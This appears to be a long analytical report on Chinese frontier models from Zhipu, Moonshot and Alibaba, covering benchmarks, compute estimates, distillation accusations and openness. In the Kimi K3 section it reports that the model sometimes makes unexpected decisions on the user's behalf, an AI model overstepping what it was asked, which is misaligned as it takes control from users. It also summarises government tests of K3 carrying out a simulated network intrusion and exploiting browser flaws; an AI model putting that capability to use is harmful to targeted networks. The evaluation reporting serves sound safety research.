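Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 60 points in August, 7 more than GLM-5.2 on the same scale, as Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* reports. Fable 5 had 62 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5 had 63. Post-training alone had thus closed seven of the nine points between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 in two months. (The 32 points that Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* now shows are on the scale of version 5.)

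Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows where the improvement came. The figures below are Zhipu's own except for those in the last row, which Artificial Analysis measured:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Carry out business tasks across several programs | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| DeepSWE | Complete programming tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
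| Toolathlon Verified | Complete tasks that need many software tools | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on the command line | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Produce professional work, such as reports | 1508 | 1769 | 1743 |

The score on AutomationBench nearly doubled, and the score on DeepSWE rose by 21 points. Both tests involve the kind of practical, many-step work that Zhipu's environments cover. Scores on academic questions, which depend more on knowledge, rose by 8 points. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score rose by only 7, but all the leading models score close to 88 on that test, so it barely distinguishes them. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, scoring 78% against 88% on the benchmark's measure of how often a model beats its competitors. KrASIA's *Z.ai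 says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* concludes that Zhipu had become more competitive in software work without overtaking Fable 5 in every area.

Some of the savings in training may be lost when the model is used. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.3 took 26.5 minutes per task on version 5 of its index, against a median of 14.7 for comparable models, and generated about 30% more tokens. Its price per token was about twice the median for open-weight models of its size.

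### Lambert's explanation

Lambert mostly rejects the common explanation that results like these come from distillation. He argues that a developer can copy a rival's answers but not its environments, the software that runs thousands of them at once, or the knowledge of how to combine them in training. Zhipu has worked on one line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry, and it recruits from one of the best computer science departments in China. Lambert believes Zhipu gets more out of its compute than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

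After sending the post to subscribers, Lambert added another explanation, which is that American data companies now sell to Chinese developers. Zhipu and its competitors may be buying many of the same environments that the leading American developers train on, then releasing the resulting models sooner. If so, Chinese developers can buy an important input to frontier training, and chip controls do not prevent it. He is very unsure how large this market is.

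His argument works well against the idea that Zhipu merely copied answers. A model that imitates finished solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes halfway through a long task, and training in an environment provides that practice. But a developer could combine the two methods by first distilling a stronger model, so that its own model succeeds at least occasionally, and then using reinforcement learning. It could also have a competitor's model write the tasks or judge the attempts. Lambert himself points to a recent paper that describes simple ways to extract the reasoning of American models, which Chinese developers could use on a large scale. Zhipu's account of GLM-5.3 therefore makes it unlikely that distillation explains the whole gain between June and August, but it leaves open how much distillation was used in the base model or the earlier post-training.

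### Did Zhipu train for the tests?

Zhipu also faces the suspicion that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Before GLM-5.2 came out, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared models' results on public and private tests. Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

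The early private results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. But it beat GPT-5.5 on an exam of messy office work that Artificial Analysis published on 19 June, after GLM-5.2's release. Zhipu couldn't have tuned the model for that exam, though tuning may explain part of its strength on public tests.

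Lambert concedes that Zhipu probably cares somewhat more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price. But he says Zhipu isn't unusual in tuning for benchmarks, since many companies buy training data for the ones they trail on. He tells sceptics that the tuning hasn't gone far enough to damage the model and that the scores are real. He still thinks GLM-5.3 is narrower than Fable 5. Zhipu had concentrated on the most valuable uses, especially programming, and the model couldn't process images.

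Lambert wrote this on the day of the release, before he had the weights to test the model at length, so his verdict on GLM-5.3 is partly a judgement about the company. Zhipu also replaced some of the original checks against cheating in SWE-Marathon and in PostTrainBench, which tests a model's ability to improve smaller models. It used a language model to inspect solutions instead, because the original checks had rejected legitimate ones. The change may well be reasonable, but it makes the scores harder to compare with other people's. The best evidence that the improvement is real is the seven-point gain Artificial Analysis found in its own tests, though many of the questions were public.

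### Tang Jie's two forecasts

In January 2026, around the time of the listing, Tang said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Other Chinese developers were also generally pessimistic early in the year about outclassing American models before 2030. By June, Tang was much more optimistic. When Elon Musk predicted on X that China would probably match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long" (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*).

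Zhipu itself had not clearly fulfilled the June forecast by 3 December. GLM-5.3 came within two points of Fable 5 in August. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November, relies on more than post-training. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that it sends each token through the same 28 layers twice. This adds processing steps and computation but no parameters. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion, but it doesn't name those models, so the claim doesn't show that GLM-5.4 matches Fable 5. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that Zhipu had published no benchmark results when the model first appeared.

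GLM-5.5 was supposed to reach that level. 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026) cites unconfirmed notes from a conversation with a Zhipu expert, which gave a release date of late October or early November. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that on 23 November management expected to release it in December with about three trillion parameters, four times the size of the current base. Zhipu evidently doesn't believe that post-training can improve the old base much further.

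Tang was right for China as a whole, though. By early November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on Artificial Analysis' long-run index, about two months before Musk's date.

Tang's January worry has held up less well, at least for public models. Moonshot got closer to the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index between April and September, and Tveit Ihle saw no sign in June that the gap was growing. But Tang's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Fable 5 is a fixed target that a follower can reach while the leader moves further ahead. Fable 5 was only days old when Tang replied to Musk, so matching it by the end of the year required China to be no more than about six and a half months behind. He was making the more modest prediction that China would keep pace, not that it would catch up.

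## Moonshot AI, and the accusation of copying American models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. Moonshot achieved this by building a much larger base model than its Chinese competitors and then adding more post-training. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of also training Kimi on the answers of American models. Cutting off Moonshot's access to those models would barely slow it down if their answers explain little of Kimi's progress, but would stop it from staying close to the leaders if they explain most of it.

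### The Kimi models before K3

Moonshot started in Beijing in 2023, and Alibaba is one of its main investors, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, introduced Kimi K2.5 in a January 2026 video, his first of that kind, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.5 with swarm of 100 parallel agents* (2026).

The current line of models began with K2 in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on K2, followed on 6 November.

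CAISI tested K2 Thinking that month and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It did well in maths, scoring 93% on one competition set against 92% for GPT-5. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, CAISI measured 56%, while Moonshot had reported 71%. CAISI also found heavy censorship in Chinese, with the model's answers agreeing with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. Early use was low, and after a month the model had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

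A source told CNBC that training K2 cost about $4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. That is plausible if the figure covers only the final training run and excludes salaries and failed experiments. An Nvidia H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. At that rate, K2's pre-training would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

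K2.5 added vision. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot mixed images into pre-training from early on because it found that text and vision then improved each other. The model could also split a job among up to 100 copies of itself working in parallel. K2.6 came out in April 2026.

### What K3's size implies about compute

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion parameters per token, more than three times as many as K2 and more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

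Moonshot has not disclosed how much data K3 trained on, as NVIDIA notes in its own listing of the model, so outsiders can only work out a range. If Moonshot used no more tokens than for K2, pre-training took

$$6\times104\times10^{9}\times15.5\times10^{12}\approx9.7\times10^{24}$$

operations, about the same as V4 Pro. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used, the figure would be 2.1 × 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips of the kind assumed above would need between four and nine weeks for this. That is a large cluster, but well short of what the leading American companies own.

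There seems to be no independent estimate of K3's training compute. The closest thing is an estimate of the quality of its pre-training by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3*. Greenblatt looked at how well K3 does maths in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning, and put its pre-training about halfway between that of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or some eight months behind.

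Moonshot says K3 also turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that is right, K3's effective pre-training compute was between 8 and 17 times K2's. Part of the gain comes from Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces ordinary attention in 69 of the 93 layers. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, this method keeps a fixed-size summary, a grid of 128 by 128 numbers for each of the layer's attention heads, instead of a cache that grows with every token. With each new token, the model fades the grid's old contents a little and writes in new information. The grid can't hold every detail, so the other 24 layers still use a form of ordinary attention.

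Moonshot also did post-training on a large scale. It created 51.2 million isolated workspaces for training and testing K3 on practical tasks, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled all nine into K3. This kind of distillation is uncontroversial because Moonshot built the specialist models itself.

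A model this big is expensive to run. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections. Moonshot ran short of computing power after the launch and paused new subscriptions.

### First on a leaderboard

K3 debuted first in the front-end coding ranking of Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' work and vote for the better one. In Arena's text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead*.

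In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), counts the results on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 test vision or tool use. The list has no hacking or biology tests and almost no serious maths. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

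Some comparisons with Fable 5 also flatter K3. On SWE-Marathon, the set of very long programming tasks, K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%, but Moonshot discloses that Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time to Fable 5's 60, and the analyst scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index and a provisional score of 155.5 for K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later gave K3 157.3, so the lag was probably somewhat shorter, but the United States still led by several months.

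### What the government testers found

CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. Their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), is dated 23 July and was updated on 12 August.

The most realistic test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The gap between K3 and the American models is larger than the number of steps suggests, because TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) explains that later steps require longer chains of actions and more specialist knowledge.

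K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and one success is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. But that success shows that K3 can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish, once someone has given it initial access. Nobody was defending the network in this test, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

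On ExploitBench, models must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards off, to measure the most the models could do, but the versions on sale have safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test. So although the best American models are much better at hacking than K3, an ordinary attacker might get more help from K3 than from an American model that refuses.

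These results cover only hacking. The testers ran few of their usual tests because of how K3 was available at the time, and its overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. The results are compatible with K3's lead in front-end coding, and they show that a model can lead a popular coding ranking yet be far behind on long, difficult tasks.

### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, describing it as K3 with much more post-training compute, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reported 65.7% for its model, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro came first in Artificial Analysis' own runs, which supports this part of Moonshot's claim. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, according to Moonshot, the share of invented answers in one test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Like Zhipu with GLM-5.3,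 Moonshot improved considerably without a new base model. It also cut its prices by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026).

Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training, including the reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this precaution, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). The reduction is small, probably because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one.

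Mint cites Bloomberg reports that investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion in a funding round, that its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, and that it may list in Hong Kong in early 2027.

### What a follower can learn from a leader's answers

In the simplest form of distillation, the follower's model receives a question $x$ together with the leader's answer, a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ Training then minimises

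$$L=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the follower's model gives to the token the leader actually produced. A token it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training pushes the model towards the leader's choices.

A company that owns both models can learn much more from each answer than an outsider can. K3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 160,000, and its owner can look up the probability of every one. An outsider usually sees only the token that the model chose.

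The quantity of answers is also limited. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of K2's pre-training data. That much data can't replace pre-training, where a model picks up most of its knowledge. If a follower's base model lacks the knowledge behind an answer, it may learn only to produce text that resembles the answer.

Answers from the leader's model are much more useful in post-training, because it needs far less data and good examples are expensive to write. They can show how to break a long job into steps, when to use a tool and what finished work should look like. scaling01 also counts it as distillation when the leader's model only judges the follower's attempts.

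Claude's answers don't reveal the model's design, so Moonshot couldn't have found Kimi Delta Attention in them. They also don't contain the environments that Lambert stresses, though a follower can watch what a leader's model does well and build tasks to match. This is hardly theft, since companies in every industry imitate their competitors.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on millions of exchanges with Anthropic's models, according to Axios. OpenAI has made similar accusations against Chinese developers. In April 2026 the White House also warned that China was distilling on an "industrial scale", according to the German broadcaster DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

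In the week after K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States could impose sanctions over the alleged theft of intellectual property, and President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models. The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying". Several leading Chinese companies also deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

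Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's count because only Anthropic can see its records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Even an accurate count would show only how many answers a company collected. Anthropic can't tell from its records how much those answers improved the company's models.

### How much distillation explains

Independent observers mostly think that Moonshot distilled American models and that it would have built a strong model anyway. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owes a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. She compares distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can raise their scores more than their understanding. In thezvi's view, distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's success but is nowhere near the full explanation.

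The best argument for this middle position is K3's size. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3's provisional score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. thezvi thinks its practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If so, there is no large jump left for distillation to explain, although earlier distillation could have helped set the trend.

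thezvi goes further and suspects that Moonshot distilled largely from Fable 5. The dates make that difficult. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, and for more than two weeks of that time Anthropic had switched it off because of the US government's ban. Moonshot had less than three weeks in which to collect answers and train on them. A last round of post-training might fit into that, but older Claude models, which had been available for much longer, are a likelier source.

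Some people have also cited K3's weakness at hacking as evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for the weakness, though the government testers had not. The idea is that Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks, so a model that learned from its answers would be weak at them. One of the people who proposed this, in a discussion that thezvi quotes, thought it more likely that open-weight models reason less well.

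Results in biology count against the refusal theory. Fable 5 refused most of the questions on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, yet K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on it. Moonshot's experiment with K3.1 Pro also counts against the theory. Removing all hacking data lowered that model's score on Moonshot's test by fewer than ten points, so a lack of hacking answers from Claude probably can't explain a score of zero on the last stage of ExploitBench. But this evidence is weak, because Moonshot's test may be much easier than ExploitBench.

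Comparing the two stages of training gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helped. Greenblatt put K3's pre-training about eight months behind, while estimates of the model's overall lag at release ranged from four to six months. Post-training would then have made up two to four months. Distillation is only one part of that, alongside Moonshot's environments, its nine teachers and whatever training data it bought. The difference is very uncertain because the estimates come from different methods, and distilled text could also have entered pre-training. Still, distillation alone seems unlikely to have saved Moonshot more than a few months.

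Followers have other advantages too. scaling01 points out that the leader has already shown them which directions work, and that the popular tests reward skills that reinforcement learning improves quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have held back their best models, which would make everyone else look closer. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. scaling01 considered whether this marks the start of large-scale distillation, but didn't trust the method enough to claim it.

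### Defences

An American developer can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious customers, showing less of a model's reasoning, or keeping its best models for approved users. All of these also affect honest customers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let users read its full reasoning, American developers came under pressure to show more of their own models' reasoning, according to thezvi. A company that hides its model's reasoning may lose business to one that doesn't. Blocking also doesn't remove the answers another developer has already collected, which remain useful for training later models.

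There is little public evidence of how well such defences worked in the autumn of 2026. All of K3.1 Pro's improvement came from post-training, where distilled answers help most, so it should have performed worse if the defences had deprived Moonshot of something essential. It still came within 64 days of the leader. But Moonshot may have gathered its material before any new restrictions took effect. Its next model, which it had not released by 3 December, will be a better test.

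## Alibaba, from open Qwen models to closed ones

Alibaba, one of Moonshot's main investors, sells computing power, while Moonshot was so short of it in July that it paused new subscriptions. The Hangzhou e-commerce company owns data centres, a cloud business and a chip-design unit called T-Head, and can fund AI research with income from its other businesses. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But since September 2025 Alibaba has kept most of its strongest models closed.

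### What Alibaba spends

Alibaba had revenue of 271.5 billion yuan ($40.5 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, including 61 billion yuan from cloud and computing services, which grew 53% from a year earlier (Alibaba, 2026). Its capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). By comparison, Moonshot's customers pay it a little over $1 billion a year. Alibaba attributed part of the increase in its spending to higher component prices and the timing of its purchases, so not all of it bought extra computing power, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

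Even Alibaba can't pay for all this out of current income. Its operations generated 15.7 billion yuan in cash that quarter, less than a third of its capital expenditure, which left it 34.5 billion yuan short. It had 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, enough to cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for about three and a half years. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that in August the company launched a $10 billion share placement to pay for computing infrastructure.

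The American companies spend far more than Alibaba. In 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, according to Capacity's *Alibaba walks tightrope on AI*. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025. That is an average of about $88 billion each, more in one year than Alibaba had pledged for three. Alibaba has since increased its spending, but four quarters like the latest one would total $30 billion, about a third of the American average for 2025.

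Alibaba plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Some of that capacity depends on expansion abroad, where draft US rules of 16 November would stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* reports that analysts at Nomura expect Alibaba and ByteDance to cope better than most independent developers because they have more chips and more money.

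T-Head's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and its newest won't go on sale until early 2027. Fong writes in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, but a newspaper column is weak evidence for such an important claim.

Alibaba's chip unit has also helped Qwen less than one might expect. Lin Junyang, known abroad as Justin Lin, led Qwen's technical work until 2026. In a January 2026 discussion translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he recalled a visit from Alibaba's chip designers in 2021. They asked whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in three years, because a new chip takes that long to develop. Lin answered that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The models did keep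 using the Transformer, and he regrets not having pushed the designers harder.

### How Qwen spread

Alibaba began publishing Qwen's weights in August 2023. One early model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The team had built it for cheap internal experiments, and Lin thought it was almost unusable. A junior colleague persuaded him to publish it anyway, because many students couldn't afford to experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version and needed something smaller to finish their degrees. Phone manufacturers then found 7 billion too big and 1.8 billion too small, so the team made models in between. Korean developers told Lin that Qwen didn't understand any Korean, and users in Pakistan asked for Urdu. By 2025 Qwen covered 119 languages and dialects.

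Alibaba's Qwen3 family of April 2025 had eight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors* (2025). Alibaba published all of them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and sell them.

People make *derivatives* of such models by training them further for a particular job or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. DeepSeek made some when it distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models based on Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. By March 2026, Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other model family, according to Luong.

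The growth in derivatives is hard to track. Alibaba claimed more than 100,000 derivatives and 300 million downloads in April 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Alibaba launches new Qwen LLMs in China's latest open-source AI breakthrough*. A year later, *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) gave 113,000 derivatives and over a billion downloads. Downloads had more than tripled while derivatives had barely increased, so the two sources probably counted derivatives differently. The total also includes compressed copies and students' experiments alongside commercial products, so it is a poor measure of how many people use any of them.

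### The largest models close

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model, in September 2025 without publishing its weights, so customers could use it only through Alibaba. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning version, was also closed. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba released three closed models within three days, including one that handles sound and images and one for AI agents. Its newer video models are also closed.

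Qwen3.8-Max seems to have been an exception. In July 2026 Alibaba presented a preview with 2.4 trillion parameters and said it planned to publish the weights, according to NDTV. The licence terms described in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* suggest it did so in August. They require anyone who earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from coding assistants built on it, to obtain a separate licence. But Artificial Analysis lists an updated version from September as proprietary, so if Alibaba did publish the weights in August, it didn't do the same for the update.

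Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, again without weights. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that also has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them per token, 25% fewer than Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but gave no date. It still offers open models that people can run themselves, such as Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. If Qwen4-Max turned out to have a dangerous fault, Alibaba could withdraw it, which it can't do with the open models.

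### Why Alibaba closed them

The most likely reason is money. Jordamøn points to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Cloud revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to about $36 billion a year. If Alibaba publishes its best model, any other cloud company can host it and undercut Alibaba without having paid for the training. The $50 million threshold in the Qwen3.8-Max licence addresses the same problem by allowing small users while requiring large competitors to negotiate.

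Alibaba loses much less business by publishing small models than by publishing large ones. Chief executive Eddie Wu argues that the small models even bring in business, because developers who run Qwen on their own machines also need cloud computing for finished products. Publishing the small models and selling access to the large ones therefore makes commercial sense.

But Moonshot and Zhipu also sell access to their models, and they still publish the weights of their best ones. Alibaba may have less to gain from publishing because it already has many cloud customers and the servers to supply them. A start-up needs attention, and publishing its weights lets other companies host models it lacks the chips to run.

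Security is a weaker explanation. Alibaba strengthened the safeguards in Qwen4-Max after a series of incidents raised fears about open-weight models and hacking. Those fears may have affected its decision in November 2026, but it had closed Qwen3-Max more than a year earlier. A change of leadership didn't start the move to closed models either. Lin, who no longer heads Qwen, was still in charge in January 2026, four months after Qwen3-Max came out.

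### How strong the best Qwen models are

For much of its history, Qwen stood out more for its popularity than for its performance. By January 2026 it had passed a billion downloads. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, was ahead of MiniMax-M2.1, from a smaller Chinese developer, but behind its other peers.

The flagships then improved quickly. Qwen3.7-Max ranked seventh on the Intelligence Index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In July, Alibaba claimed that the next model, Qwen3.8-Max, was second only to Claude Fable 5. It scored 58 when Artificial Analysis tested it at its launch in August, up 11 points from Qwen3.7-Max but behind Kimi K3 and a handful of closed models.

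Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September model 34 points on version 5 of the index, 2 more than GLM-5.3. Alibaba therefore counts as near the frontier, since even Zhipu's older GLM-5.2 qualifies. However, Qwen took 43 minutes per task, compared with 26.5 for GLM-5.3, which was already slow.

For Qwen4-Max the detailed figures come from Alibaba, according to TecAdmin:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ProgramBench |
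|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 69.3 | 27.9 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 43.4 | 67.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 | 43.4 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.2 | – | 56.1 | 52.5 |

Qwen4-Max has a tiny lead on DeepSWE and a slightly larger one on Agents' Last Exam, where it also improved most on its predecessor. It is far behind on command-line work, and its ProgramBench score is less than half of Opus 5.5's. So Alibaba's claim to rival Anthropic and OpenAI holds for some tasks at best.

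The Terminal-Bench column also shows how much a developer's choice of set-up can matter. Moonshot had reported 66.4% for Opus 5.5, about 7 points more than Alibaba did. Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's figures but trails it by almost 8 points on Alibaba's. The two companies may have used different agent software or allowed different amounts of reasoning. Because results can vary this much, a lead of 0.2 points on DeepSWE means very little.

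Qwen4-Max is probably Alibaba's most capable model, but it is not available for download. Most of the popular Qwen models are much smaller, and people choose them because they are free, easy to adapt and able to run on modest hardware. Counting downloads or derivative models would therefore have overstated Alibaba's position at the frontier in January 2026, and would leave out Qwen4-Max.

### Lin's forecast

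Lin gave his forecast on 10 January 2026, at a conference in Beijing that Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question. In ChinaTalk's translation he put the chance at 20% and added that this was already very optimistic.

News reports gave Lin's estimate as "less than 20 percent", which is a fair summary of his view, since he considered 20% generous. The reports differ on what he was predicting. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* describes the estimate as the chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes it as the chance that one leapfrogs them through fundamental breakthroughs, which is a narrower event.

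His main reason was compute. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said that OpenAI and others devoted a huge share of theirs to research on the next generation of models. Qwen already used the vast majority of its compute to meet existing commitments. Because Qwen is part of a cloud company, its researchers also have to compete with customers for the same chips.

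The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American developer has ten times Qwen's compute and uses half of it for research, while Qwen can spare a tenth. The American developer then has

$$10\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}=50$$

times as much compute for research. These shares are only illustrative, but they show why a developer can keep up with released models and still have little chance of inventing the next method first.

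Estimates of training compute fit Lin's range. Luong gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, which is 33 times as much. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much text it used for Qwen4-Max. If it was the 36 trillion tokens it used for Qwen3-Max, pre-training took

$$6\times71\times10^{9}\times36\times10^{12}\approx1.5\times10^{25}$$

operations, no more than the year before. Alibaba may well have used more text, but it would have needed over 30 times as much to reach Grok 4's total.

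Lin also saw some advantages in having few chips. Developers with plenty waste many of them on models that turn out to be useless, he said, while those with few have to design their algorithms and hardware to work together. He thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming more willing to take risks. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, was more hopeful on the same panel. He thought China's chances were quite high because Chinese companies quickly reproduce any discovery and often improve on it. But he too named the supply of chips as a main obstacle, along with a shortage of people willing to try unproven ideas.

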